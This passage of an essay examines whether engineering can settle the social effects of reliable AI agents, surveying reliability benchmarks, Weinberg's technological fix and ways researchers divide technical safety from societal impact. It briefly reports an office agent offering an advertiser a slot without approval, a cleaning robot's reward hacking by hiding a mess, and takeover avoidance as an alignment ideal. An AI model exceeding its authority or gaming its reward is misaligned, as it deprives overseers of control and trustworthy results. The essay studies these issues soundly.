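# What engineering can and cannot settle about the social effects of reliable AI agents

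## Reliable agents and the questions that reliability leaves open

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as buying, writing code or sending messages, with little human direction. Much of the research on agents concerns whether they do what someone asked, every time and without causing damage. Other work, in philosophy, law, economics and computer science, concerns how agents affect other people, such as those who sell to an agent, compete with its owner or used to do its job. Writers disagree about how far engineers could settle questions about these effects by building better agents.

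Suppose a furniture company uses an agent that never makes mistakes to do its purchasing. The agent collects quotes for timber, hinges and packaging, negotiates, places the orders, and keeps to its budget and instructions. The deliveries arrive, and the company pays less than before.

The company's owner might still wonder whether the firm could go back to buying for itself if the agent's vendor tripled the fee. A small sawmill that lost the contract could ask whether the agent weighed its bid the same way it weighed larger mills' bids, and where to complain if it didn't. The buyer who held the job for fifteen years could ask what is left of a trade that took most of those years to learn. A regulator could ask who is responsible when several hundred companies run the same agent and the same few suppliers win everywhere. None of these people is reporting a fault in the agent, so repairing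 it is not the obvious response.

Companies are close to this. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (2025) describes a path from tools that assist a human negotiator, through systems that adjust prices within set limits, to full autonomy. The trade publication PYMNTS reported in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) that agents were already negotiating terms at scale while companies worked out how much authority software should have. In a Gartner survey reported in *Chief procurement officers stalling on required AI role redesign* (Gibson, 2026), 63% of senior procurement leaders expected AI to improve their function's performance significantly within three years, but only 25% had redesigned jobs because of it.

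### The people around an agent

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The developer builds the model or the agent, and the deployer puts it to use. One organisation can hold several of these roles, as the furniture company does by being both principal and deployer. Several organisations can also share a role, such as that of developer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act separates the provider of a general-purpose model from the provider of a system that runs on it. This separation matters in practice because a model's provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only after another firm has connected the model to particular tools in a particular workplace.

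In agency law, the body of law about people who act for others, the sawmill is a third party. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes the third party as whoever the agent deals with for the principal, typically a seller. That sense is too narrow for the case above, because the displaced buyer never dealt with the agent. Here, "third party" therefore means anyone an agent affects other than its principal, developer or deployer, including the sawmill, its employees and the displaced buyer.

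Remedies can be technical or institutional. A technical measure changes an agent or the software around it, for example through training, testing, logging or access limits. An institutional measure changes rules, rights, ownership or organisations, for example through liability law, collective bargaining or competition policy. If the sawmill complains, a log of how the agent scored each bid would be a technical measure, and a losing bidder's right to read that log would be an institutional one. Some institutional measures need no new software. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the CMA, Britain's competition and consumer regulator, says that a business is responsible if an AI agent it uses does something illegal, however the agent works inside.

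### What reliability means

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from the practice of the aviation and nuclear industries. It uses "reliable" in a sense closer to that of engineers in those industries than to "usually right", which is what people often mean by the word.

Consistency means that the agent behaves the same way when someone runs it again under identical conditions. An agent that approves a refund on Monday and declines an identical request on Tuesday is inconsistent, even if its average performance is good. Robustness means that performance holds up when conditions change slightly. A customer who types "end my plan" should get the same result as one who types "cancel my subscription". Predictability means that people can tell in advance when the agent will fail. When it reports 80% confidence,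 it should be right about 80% of the time, so that people know which answers to check. Safety here means that the agent's failures do limited damage. Deleting the customer database is a worse failure than sorting a list badly because it is harder to undo.

An agent with a high average success rate can still be likely to fail at least once over many runs. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time and each run is independent of the others, its chance of ten successes in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%. At a 99.9% success rate, the chance of ten in a row is about 99%, but the chance of a thousand in a row is only about 37%.

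The independence of the failures matters, though. An agent that always succeeds on 95% of its tasks and always fails on the other 5% has the same average, but if the company repeats any one order ten times, the chance that all ten runs succeed is 95%, because that order either always works or always fails. For ten different orders picked at random, the chance is again 60%. An operator can learn which tasks this agent fails and stop assigning them to it, which isn't possible when failures are equally likely on every task. This difference is Rabanser and colleagues' main reason for measuring reliability separately from accuracy.

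The February 2026 version of their study covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 18 months, on two benchmarks. GAIA tests general assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. The researchers ran each task five times, rephrased the instructions, injected faults into the tools and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. They used the results to calculate twelve metrics across the four dimensions. Over the 18 months, accuracy rose substantially but reliability improved only modestly. Rephrasing an instruction lowered many models' performance more than a technical fault did.

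Readers of the preprint found a mistake in one of the twelve metrics, outcome consistency. The metric should range from 1, when every run of a task ends the same way, to 0, when half the runs succeed and half fail. The corrected formula for a single task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent with four successes in five scores 0.36. The original formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, which made agents look less consistent than they were. The researchers fixed it, added newer models and found the same general trend.

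An agent that fails five times out of five also scores 1, because the formula measures consistency regardless of success. A perfect purchasing agent would need high accuracy as well.

### Where things stand in late 2026

In late November 2026, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online dashboard for the same project, listed 15 agents. Their accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%. Their overall reliability, which is the average of their consistency, predictability and robustness scores, ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. The researchers report safety separately because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 on outcome consistency, about as high as the leading agents, largely because it repeatedly failed the same tasks.

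These figures support a gap between capability and reliability, but perhaps a smaller one than the headline suggests. Even the lowest reliability scores are high, which leaves less room for improvement. Moving from the worst score in the table to the best closes about three quarters of the distance to perfect accuracy and a little more than half of the distance to perfect reliability. The makers of the newest models listed, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, have since replaced them.

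*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on single questions rather than agent tasks. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam or reading the colours on a neon sign, and come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their chance of getting all sixteen answers right, with four tries at each of four variants, averaged 86%. The researchers had picked questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so everyday questions would probably give higher figures. People working without tools got 90.8% right on the original question in each family, but they were not given the sixteen-answer test.

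Agents do much worse at office work. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a simulated working day in an office, with language models playing the colleagues. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 68.2% of the 100 tasks on a single run. Of the tasks with three scored runs, it passed 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. The tasks are also hard for people. Professionals working alone in the same role fully passed 6.2% of their workdays, though the company was unfamiliar to them and the clock ran at eight times normal speed.

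Which agent is best can depend on whether one success is enough. In the software tasks of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36, but GPT-6 Astra earned it in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each of 507 business tasks twenty times. Comparing three of these results with the coin-toss calculation shows how far real failures are from being independent.

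| Test | Model | One run | Every run | Every run, if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% (16 runs) | 70% |
| Barres and colleagues | GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 50.0% (3 runs) | 32% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% (20 runs) | 0.002% |

In every row the model does better than the coin. Its failures cluster on particular tasks, which is the more manageable pattern. Almost all of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures on the easy questions fit this pattern, since it gets 97.8% right on a single try and 97.5% right on all four tries at the same question. This is more useful to someone who repeats one kind of order and has tested it than to a company whose orders keep changing.

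The office agents passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work, but only 69.7% of those that depended on other people's authority, confidences or interests. In one task the agent, acting as a television programming director, rebuilt a schedule correctly and told everyone who needed to know. But on two of three runs it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. More reasoning time cut failures to do something required by 30%, but cut failures to hold back, like this one, by only 10%.

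### Granting the reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, an essay that accompanied the February study, that agents need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy for unsupervised use in high-stakes settings. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. They acknowledge that they could be wrong, since a straight line through their own data would reach perfect reliability in about three years. But they distrust that projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

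What such an agent would leave undone matters more here than the forecast. Rabanser and colleagues' reliability study excludes value alignment and uses "safety" only for the severity of operational failures. Writers in the field define both terms in competing ways. The researchers add that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended.

They also consider the objection that a perfectly accurate agent would automatically be reliable, just as a perfectly accurate classifier is automatically fair because it makes no errors that could fall more heavily on one group than another. They agree, but reply that current models are nowhere near perfect accuracy. Even perfect accuracy, however, would remove only the unfairness that consists of unequal error rates. The sawmill may have lost its contract because the agent correctly followed the company's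 instruction to favour suppliers that could deliver in bulk.

From here on, we assume the agent is reliable, meaning that it always does what its principal asks, within the authority the principal gave it and without accidents. This rules out the unapproved offer to the advertiser, because that agent exceeded its authority. Reliability does not ensure that the principal's request is a good one, or give third parties a say in it.

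Reliability leaves open questions of fairness, accountability, power and meaningful work. Fairness concerns how agents' choices divide gains and losses among people, including those who have a worse agent or none. Accountability requires an actor to explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The sawmill does not yet know who, if anyone, is accountable to it in this way. Power concerns who comes to decide for others or to control something they can no longer do without. The agent's vendor may gain such power over the furniture company. Meaningful work gives a person goods beyond pay, such as achievement, autonomy, skill, contribution or fellowship. The displaced buyer could lose all of these even if the company kept paying her.

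## When a social problem can be solved by a technical fix

The hope that engineers could settle social questions is much older than AI agents. Its best-known advocate was Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American centre for nuclear research. Weinberg (1966) argued in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* that social problems are hard because solving them means persuading many people to change what they do, while technical projects depend on far fewer decisions. He therefore asked which social problems engineers could turn into technical ones. He called the result a "technological fix", and *Beyond the Technological Fix* (Weinberg, 1978) defines it as a way of resolving a social problem through technology "with little or no alteration of social behavior".

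His examples work in different ways. A safer car protects people without anyone having to reform drunk drivers. Desalination gives dry regions more water without requiring anyone to use less or give up their share. With an intrauterine device, a woman decides about contraception once, rather than every day as with the pill. The hydrogen bomb, another of his examples, keeps the peace because leaders fear for their own survival, whether or not they have become wiser.

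Weinberg had reservations from the start. He called such fixes "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold for a while but can give way to a new problem, as the peace kept by the bomb might. He also conceded that technology would never replace social engineering, and claimed only that it provides more options and more time. The historian Sean Johnston, in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), describes him as cautious when he wrote for social scientists but optimistic in front of engineering graduates.

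By 1978 he also thought that interstate highways had done much to run down American cities, and that one technical fix tended to require another until society became a patchwork of "band-aids". But he held that social fixes have side effects too. The 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, which the United States introduced to save oil, probably also saved 10,000 lives a year, but it made drivers' trips longer. A more efficient car would have saved the oil without slowing drivers down.

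Weinberg's comparison of nuclear and fossil power in the same talk also applies to agents. A reactor that its staff run and guard properly does little harm, so the objections to nuclear power concern what happens when something fails, whereas a coal plant emits carbon dioxide even when everything works. If the furniture company's purchasing agent orders the wrong timber, the mistake is like a reactor accident. The sawmill's lost contract is more like the carbon dioxide, because it can happen even when the agent works correctly.

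He thought even reactors needed more than engineering. He expected technical measures to stop small groups from stealing nuclear material, but he believed that stopping more states from acquiring weapons would also take political institutions. Because reactors stay radioactive for so long, he wanted a permanent profession to look after them, like the one that has maintained the Dutch dikes for about a thousand years.

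### Three rules for choosing a fix

Weinberg's examples do not amount to a test for telling in advance which problems suit a fix. Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson proposed one in *Nature* in 2008. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* sets out their three rules:

1. The technology largely contains the link between cause and effect, so that using it is most of what it takes to solve the problem.
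2. People can judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Researchers can improve a standardised technical core that already exists.

Vaccination meets all three conditions. A vaccine acts on nearly everything that matters in preventing the disease, so it works even in what Sarewitz and Nelson call a "notoriously dysfunctional" health system. People can measure its effect by counting who falls ill. The core, the vaccine itself, is more than two centuries old, so each generation of researchers has had something to improve. Its inventors relied on folk wisdom and trial and error, long before anyone had a good theory of immunity.

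Sarewitz and Nelson's contrasting example is teaching children to read. In 1966, Weinberg had suggested that cheap computers could improve elementary teaching without anyone first improving the teachers. Four decades later, Sarewitz and Nelson found that no method of teaching reading had achieved lasting dominance, despite the many technologies available, and that there was no compelling evidence of progress even over a century. That may be too harsh, since many researchers think there is good evidence for phonics, which teaches children to match letters with sounds. But a method still needs a skilled teacher to carry it out with children who differ from one another. The lecture slides *The uneven evolution of human know how* describe education in general as a technology with a "weak core", meaning that results depend on skill and dedication and vary from case to case. Tight routines often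 make those results worse.

Vaccination also shows a limit of the rules. A vaccine itself produces immunity in the person who receives it, but stopping an epidemic requires enough people to accept vaccination. Sarewitz and Nelson argued that opposition had not held back the long-term advance of vaccine technology. But measles has since returned to places where many parents refuse a highly effective vaccine.

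Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, tried to turn the rules into a calculation. Experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a formula combines the scores. A zero on any rule must give zero overall, and a perfect score on one rule must make the result depend only on the other two. Multiplying the scores meets both requirements. For example, a technology with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 would get about 0.41.

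But Almudi and colleagues also point out that Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery with neither a body of theory nor a standard core to build on. Anyone applying their formula would presumably have rejected his project. The rules are therefore better for finding problems where research will probably succeed soon than for declaring the others hopeless.

### Problems without an agreed test

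Many social problems don't meet the rule about uncontroversial criteria. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and planning at Berkeley, called such problems "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil. They called a chess problem "tame" because everyone can see what the task is and whether someone has solved it. A wicked problem has no definitive statement, since each way of stating it already points towards a solution. Defining poverty as a shortage of income, for example, suggests giving people money, while defining it as a lack of skills suggests training them. Planners can't tell when they have finished, and usually stop because they run out of time, money or patience. People then judge the result as better or worse according to their own interests and values.

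The furniture company's displaced buyer has a problem of this sort. Severance pay would solve it if the problem is her lost wages, but not if it is the loss of her trade. Retraining wouldn't solve it if her complaint is that nobody consulted her.

Weinberg had noticed the same difficulty in 1966, when he asked how anyone would know that a city was renewed or its air clean enough. He took this as a reason to prefer the technical version of a problem, where success is easier to recognise. He even doubted that people would have worried as much about an energy shortage if nuclear power had not been available as the solution. A critic could take that remark as a warning that people may end up working on whichever problem suits the technology they have.

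Wicked problems often have tame parts, though. A log can show whether the agent scored the sawmill's bid by the company's stated criteria, but not whether the company should favour suppliers that deliver in bulk.

### Five abstraction traps

Computer scientists often use abstraction, which means describing a system only by its inputs and outputs and leaving out everything around it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this habit misleads researchers who try to make machine-learning models fair. They say fairness is a property of social systems, such as hiring or criminal justice, and not of the tools used in them. They describe five mistakes, which they call traps. Their examples are mostly models that advise judges and employers, but all five mistakes are also possible with agents.

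Designers fall into the framing trap when they model too little of the system that ought to be fair. A score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date may come with a guarantee about racial disparities, but a judge decides whom to detain and may follow the score only some of the time. Suppose a purchasing agent recommends 20 out of 100 small mills and 20 out of 100 large ones, and a manager approves all 20 of the large mills but only 10 of the small ones. Large mills then win contracts twice as often. An agent that signed the contracts itself would remove this disparity, but its designers could still overlook other sources of disparity, such as which mills hear about the contracts.

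Programmers value code they can reuse anywhere, but what counts as fair changes with the setting. Selbst and colleagues call this the portability trap, and they warn that even two courts may differ too much to share a tool. A company might take an agent that buys hinges and use it to book carers for elderly people. Switching repeatedly to the cheapest supplier does no harm with hinges, but it could leave a frail person with a new stranger every few days.

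The formalism trap is to treat a formula as the full meaning of a concept such as fairness. Under an American hiring guideline, it is a warning sign of discrimination if one group's selection rate falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. As Selbst and colleagues explain, falling below that threshold only starts a legal argument. The employer can reply that its test is necessary for the job, and the applicant can answer that a less discriminatory test would work equally well. A recruiting agent that keeps every group above 80% satisfies the formula, but a rejected applicant may still have nobody to make that case to. Formulas for fairness can also conflict, and choosing between them takes more than mathematics.

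People also respond to a new technology, and designers who ignore this fall into the ripple effect trap. When two similar hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used the machines in an existing struggle over authority. Suppliers who learn that a purchasing agent rewards fast delivery will probably emphasize speed in their bids, and may neglect the repairs and advice that the agent doesn't measure. The company's managers may also come to care less about repairs and advice.

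The solutionism trap is failing to consider that the best answer may involve no new technology. For example, a city might build an agent to help residents complete a forty-page benefits form when it could have shortened the form. Courts could release people charged with nonviolent crimes by default instead of using a fairer risk score.

Selbst and colleagues suggest checking for the traps in roughly the reverse order, so that designers ask whether to build anything before asking how. UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* turns the list into questions for developers. This still leaves room for engineering. Selbst and colleagues want designers to model at least one social element, such as the judge's decision, but they admit that nobody can include everything and give no rule for how much is enough.

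### What technical fixes do well

A fair assessment of technical fixes should compare them with persuasion and politics as they actually work. Weinberg took from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader the point that safer cars would reduce deaths sooner, and probably more surely, than a campaign for careful driving. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, sets out a similar argument about climate change. Governments fight over who should bear the burden of cutting emissions, but if clean technology becomes cheaper than fossil fuel, every country will want it anyway. Similarly, a developer of AI agents could limit how many requests for quotes its product sends to any one supplier. That would protect thousands of small firms at once, without anyone having to persuade each customer to be considerate.

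The philosopher Arne Naess objected that technological fixes tend to protect current ways of life and economic interests, as Johnston recounts in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. Safer cars, for example, leave people dependent on cars, but they save lives during the decades it would take to change transport.

We cannot really keep technology out of social questions, because design has social effects whether or not anyone wants them. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) gives the example of a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. It cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only very large growers. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while production rose. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated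 32,000 jobs. Nobody appears to have intended these effects, and no fault in the harvester caused them.

Winner's more famous example is a set of low bridges on Long Island. He claimed that the planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep out buses, and so the poor and Black New Yorkers who rode them. Later scholars have contested that story, but Winner's argument about the harvester doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

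Design can also remedy an injustice. During the 1970s, disabled Americans pointed out that ordinary buses, buildings and sidewalks shut them out of public life, mostly through neglect, and designers began to rebuild all three. The changes were technical, but it took a political movement to establish that they were necessary.

In a related argument, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1999) wrote in *The Code Is the Law* that programmers' code already regulates people, and that the open questions are how it does so and whether it does so in public view. *Regulation by Software* explains this idea by comparing software to physical architecture. A driver can break a speed limit and defend the decision in court, but can't drive through a wall. Likewise, a human buyer who finds a bargain can exceed her budget and explain herself afterwards, but an agent with a hard spending limit can't. A company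 that sets such a limit has made a rule about who may use judgement, even if it thinks of the limit as a software setting.

"Technical" and "institutional" remain useful words for measures, but they do not sort problems into those for engineers and those for everyone else.

### Three questions for any proposed measure

The work on fixes, wicked problems and abstraction suggests three questions to ask about a measure, whether it is technical or institutional.

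1. Is there an agreed target? The people affected should be able to agree on what would count as success, at least for the part of the problem that the measure addresses.
2. Does the measure act on the cause? Weinberg mentioned, as a fanciful fix, free air conditioning for Black families in Watts, a district of Los Angeles, on the theory that riots go with hot weather. Cooler homes would not have changed what the rioters were angry about.
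3. Who must cooperate for it to work? A measure is easier to carry out when few people have to act, when they have to act only once, and when they lose little by it.

Applied to four measures that the furniture company might consider, the questions get quite different answers.

| Measure | Agreed target? | Acts on the cause? | Who must cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spending limit that the agent cannot exceed | Yes: the owner sets the amount | Yes: the software blocks larger orders | The company alone |
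| A log of how the agent scored each bid | Partly: the sawmill may accept the scoring but reject the criteria | Only if the agent misapplied the criteria | The company, which has to let losing bidders read it |
| A tool for moving records and settings to another vendor | Mostly: the company wants to be able to leave if the fee triples | Partly: the company also needs a rival vendor | The current vendor, which could lose a customer |
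| A setting that reserves some purchases for the human buyer | No: the owner wants savings and the buyer wants skilled work | Partly: it depends on whether those purchases need her skill | The company, for as long as the agent would be cheaper |

A measure with a weak answer can still be useful, and the weakness shows what else it needs. The transfer tool, for example, needs a vendor that sees some advantage in offering it, or a law requiring the vendor to offer it.

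## How writers separate technical safety from social impact

Since 2016, AI researchers have separated technical safety from societal impact in several ways. Technical safety is the work of making AI systems behave as specified and avoid accidents. Societal impact is the effect of AI use on groups, institutions and relations between people. Different writers divide the problems by subject, by what a system should be aligned with, by what causes the harm, or by how broad a view is needed to see the harm.

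To compare these lines, suppose several thousand employers use the same hiring agent. It searches for candidates, reads applications, conducts first interviews and sends each employer a shortlist. It follows every instruction, breaks no law and makes no mistakes. After five years the employers need half as many recruiters as before, and hardly any junior posts are left in which to learn the trade.

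### Accidents and other subjects

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set much of the early agenda for technical safety in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their subject is accidents, which they define as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of AI systems. They illustrate five problems with a cleaning robot:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
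- Reward hacking: it covers up a mess so that it no longer sees one.
- Scalable oversight: people have too little time to check all of its work.
- Safe exploration: it tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: it applies what it learned in offices to a factory floor, where the same methods are dangerous.

Amodei and colleagues support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy but leave it to others. The recruiters' job losses are a subject for that other work, because the hiring agent has not had an accident.

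However, one problem can belong to two subjects on a list. A different hiring agent might learn from past decisions to reject people who have taken a career break. The employers using it never asked for that, and they would lose good applicants as a result. Because this behaviour is unintended, harmful and caused by poor design, it is an accident as well as a fairness problem.

### What a system should be aligned with

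Alignment is agreement between a system's behaviour and a stated target, and writers disagree about the target. Paul Christiano, who worked on the 2016 agenda with Amodei, chose a narrow one. His *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares it to a human assistant, who can try to help and still misunderstand a request. An agent that misreads a job description and shortlists the wrong people could therefore be aligned but incompetent. Christiano's talk the following year, *Current Work in AI Alignment*, treats coping with the effects of AI as a separate task from making it competent or aligned. The recruiters' case is part of coping with those effects.

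The philosopher Iason Gabriel divides alignment itself into two parts in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). The technical part is working out how to encode values or principles in a system so that it reliably acts on them, and the normative part is deciding which ones, if any, to encode. Gabriel doesn't think engineers can do the technical part in isolation, because their methods may favour some values over others. For example, a system that learns by maximising a numerical reward may suit a moral theory based on adding up good outcomes better than one based on rights. The hiring agent's developers have finished the technical part, but even an answer to the normative part might not settle the recruiters' case. Someone could approve of every value in the agent and every shortlist it produces and still regret what happened to the occupation.

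Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct from social alignment by whose goals a system serves. A system is directly aligned if it achieves its operator's goals. Social alignment concerns its effects on larger groups, including costs the operator imposes on other people (externalities). They expect direct alignment to depend mostly on better engineering and social alignment on governance, because people's goals conflict. The hiring agent is directly aligned. Whether it is socially aligned depends on how one weighs the recruiters' losses against cheaper hiring. Economists usually treat a job lost to a cheaper competitor differently from pollution, because the employer's savings offset at least part of the worker's loss.

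"Alignment" has so many uses that Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, ask of each one what people are trying to align and with what. They describe three ideals.

- Task reliability: the behaviour that developers can measure should match their intentions. Any shortfall from the most competent output counts as misalignment, so this covers more than Rabanser and colleagues' four dimensions of reliability.
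- Social judiciousness: AI systems, in the settings where people use them, should meet some outside standard of what is good for society. A system is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable social trends.
- Takeover avoidance: the goals of very advanced future systems should not lead them to take control away from people.

The hiring agent falls short only on social judiciousness, and only if the decline of recruiting is undesirable. Jha and colleagues also place "thick" alignment under this ideal. The sociologists Jacob Foster and Alondra Nelson used the term in 2023 for alignment that considers the social setting in which people use a system. It echoes "thick description", the anthropologists' term for an account of what an action means to the people involved.

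Jha and colleagues argue that the three ideals compete. A recommendation system that wins more clicks by making people addicted does its task well but harms society. Training a model to make fewer false statements reduces misinformation, but it also makes the model more capable, which worries researchers who expect a capable system to use its abilities against people. Jha and colleagues accept that some projects, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, can serve several ideals at once. They propose measuring how often the ideals conflict but have not yet done so. Their examples still show that a laboratory can't assume that progress on one kind of alignment is progress on the others.

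### Causes and levels of harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, noticed that most discussions sorted risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the system that failed or the person who abused it. They added a third category, structure, for the incentives and institutions around that step. In 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software had not recognised her correctly, but Uber's engineers had also disabled its emergency braking while the company was under pressure to show progress. Structural risks can also arise when a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it. The hiring agent does this because an employer that keeps all its recruiters pays more than its rivals do.

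*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into four categories. AGI means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system doesn't know that its output will do harm. A structural risk comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, so changing one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards would not have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They leave structural risks to others because addressing them requires new norms and institutions.

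The test for structural risks gives an odd result for the hiring agent. If ten vendors sell similar agents, the loss of recruiters' jobs is structural, because employers would replace any agent that one vendor withdrew. If only one vendor can build such an agent, the loss is not structural, because that vendor's decision alone could save the jobs. The recruiters are equally badly off in both cases. The test is more useful for determining how many parties must cooperate in a remedy than for classifying the harm someone has suffered.

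Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide evaluations into three levels. At the level of capability, a tester might ask whether a model produces false statements; at the level of human interaction, whether people believe them; and at the level of systemic impact, whether the public comes to trust its sources of information less. Most of the evaluations they reviewed were at the level of capability. They count all three levels as safety evaluation, although they expect governments and other outside bodies to do much of the work on systemic impact.

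| Writers | What is on the technical side | Where the recruiters' lost jobs fall |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Accidents | Economics and policy, which they leave to others |
| Christiano | Whether the agent tries to do what its operator wants | Coping with the effects of AI |
| Gabriel | How to encode values | Partly under the question of which values to encode |
| Korinek and Balwit | Direct alignment | Social alignment, if the losses outweigh the gains |
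| Jha and colleagues | Task reliability, most clearly | Social judiciousness, if the decline is undesirable |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accidents, and some protection against misuse | Structure |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse and misalignment | Structural risk, if no single party could have prevented it |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Capability | Systemic impact, which they still count as safety |

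These writers largely agree on how to classify the recruiters' case, but not that of the agent that rejects people with career breaks. Amodei and colleagues would leave the agent to fairness researchers, although its behavior also fits their definition of an accident. Shah and colleagues would call the behavior a mistake, and Weidinger and colleagues would hold that a capability test could detect it. A company that promises to handle "the technical risks" may therefore mean quite different things, depending on which of these distinctions it is using.

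### Reasons to keep a line

A narrow definition of safety gives engineers claims they can test. They can run an agent a thousand times and count how often it exceeds its authority. Nobody can test this way whether the agent is good for recruiters as a group, because that would take years and a comparison with what would have happened without the agent.

A claim that is easy to test may still be about the wrong thing. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. One technical researcher complained that people invent a scale from 0 to 100 and then treat it as the measure of goodness. Social effects can also be tested, but more slowly. For example, an economist can compare recruiters' employment in regions where companies adopted the agent early with employment in regions where they adopted it late. Because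 the methods differ, it makes sense to test social effects separately from technical safety, but not to leave them untested.

Another argument for separating technical safety from social impact is the division of labour. People who know how to train a model rarely know how to design unemployment insurance. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe engineers' related complaint that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" don't specify what to change in a model.

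Separating technical safety from social impact causes trouble when a fix for one affects the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, cite research in which methods for reducing toxic speech made language models more biased against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that making a learning system both private and resistant to attack is harder than achieving either alone. If each team tests only for the property it works on, neither will see how its changes have weakened the other's.

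Some researchers also fear that a broad definition would draw attention away from catastrophic risks. If "safety" covers every social harm, a laboratory could report steady progress on safety while neglecting a small chance of disaster. Critics reply that attention to unlikely future disasters takes money and talent away from harms that people already suffer. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Both sides tend to assume that the catastrophic risks are the technical ones.

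### Reasons to reject it

Raji and Dobbe (2020), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, examined real incidents and concluded that the 2016 agenda captures only some of what goes wrong. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) develops an alternative based on system safety, a branch of engineering that Nancy Leveson helped develop for aircraft, spacecraft and other dangerous machinery. Its central claim is that safety is a property of the whole system of machines, operators, managers and regulators. One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its legs and software each worked as specified, but the software probably mistook the jolt of the legs unfolding for a touchdown and turned off the engines too early.

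Testing the hiring agent on its own could miss failures of this sort, for instance if managers stop reading applications because the shortlists are usually good. But system safety does not automatically cover the recruiters' jobs. Leveson's method begins with a list of losses that stakeholders consider unacceptable. Recruiters might list the loss of their occupation, but employers probably wouldn't, so what the analysis covers depends on who helps write the list.

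Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argue in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, that technologists alone should not decide which risks count, which harms matter and which values AI systems should follow. They also warn that solving the technical problem would still leave powerful companies free to use aligned systems for their own ends.

Someone could accept all of this and still separate technical work from social choices. A legislature decides how much lead drinking water may contain, and chemists measure the lead. Similarly, the public could choose the aims of AI systems and engineers could carry them out, provided that a fair procedure for choosing them exists. This division is harder to maintain for AI than for water because, as Gabriel argues, an engineer's training method can affect which aims a system is able to follow, whereas a chemist's instruments have no effect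 on how much lead is acceptable.

### How separate the researchers are

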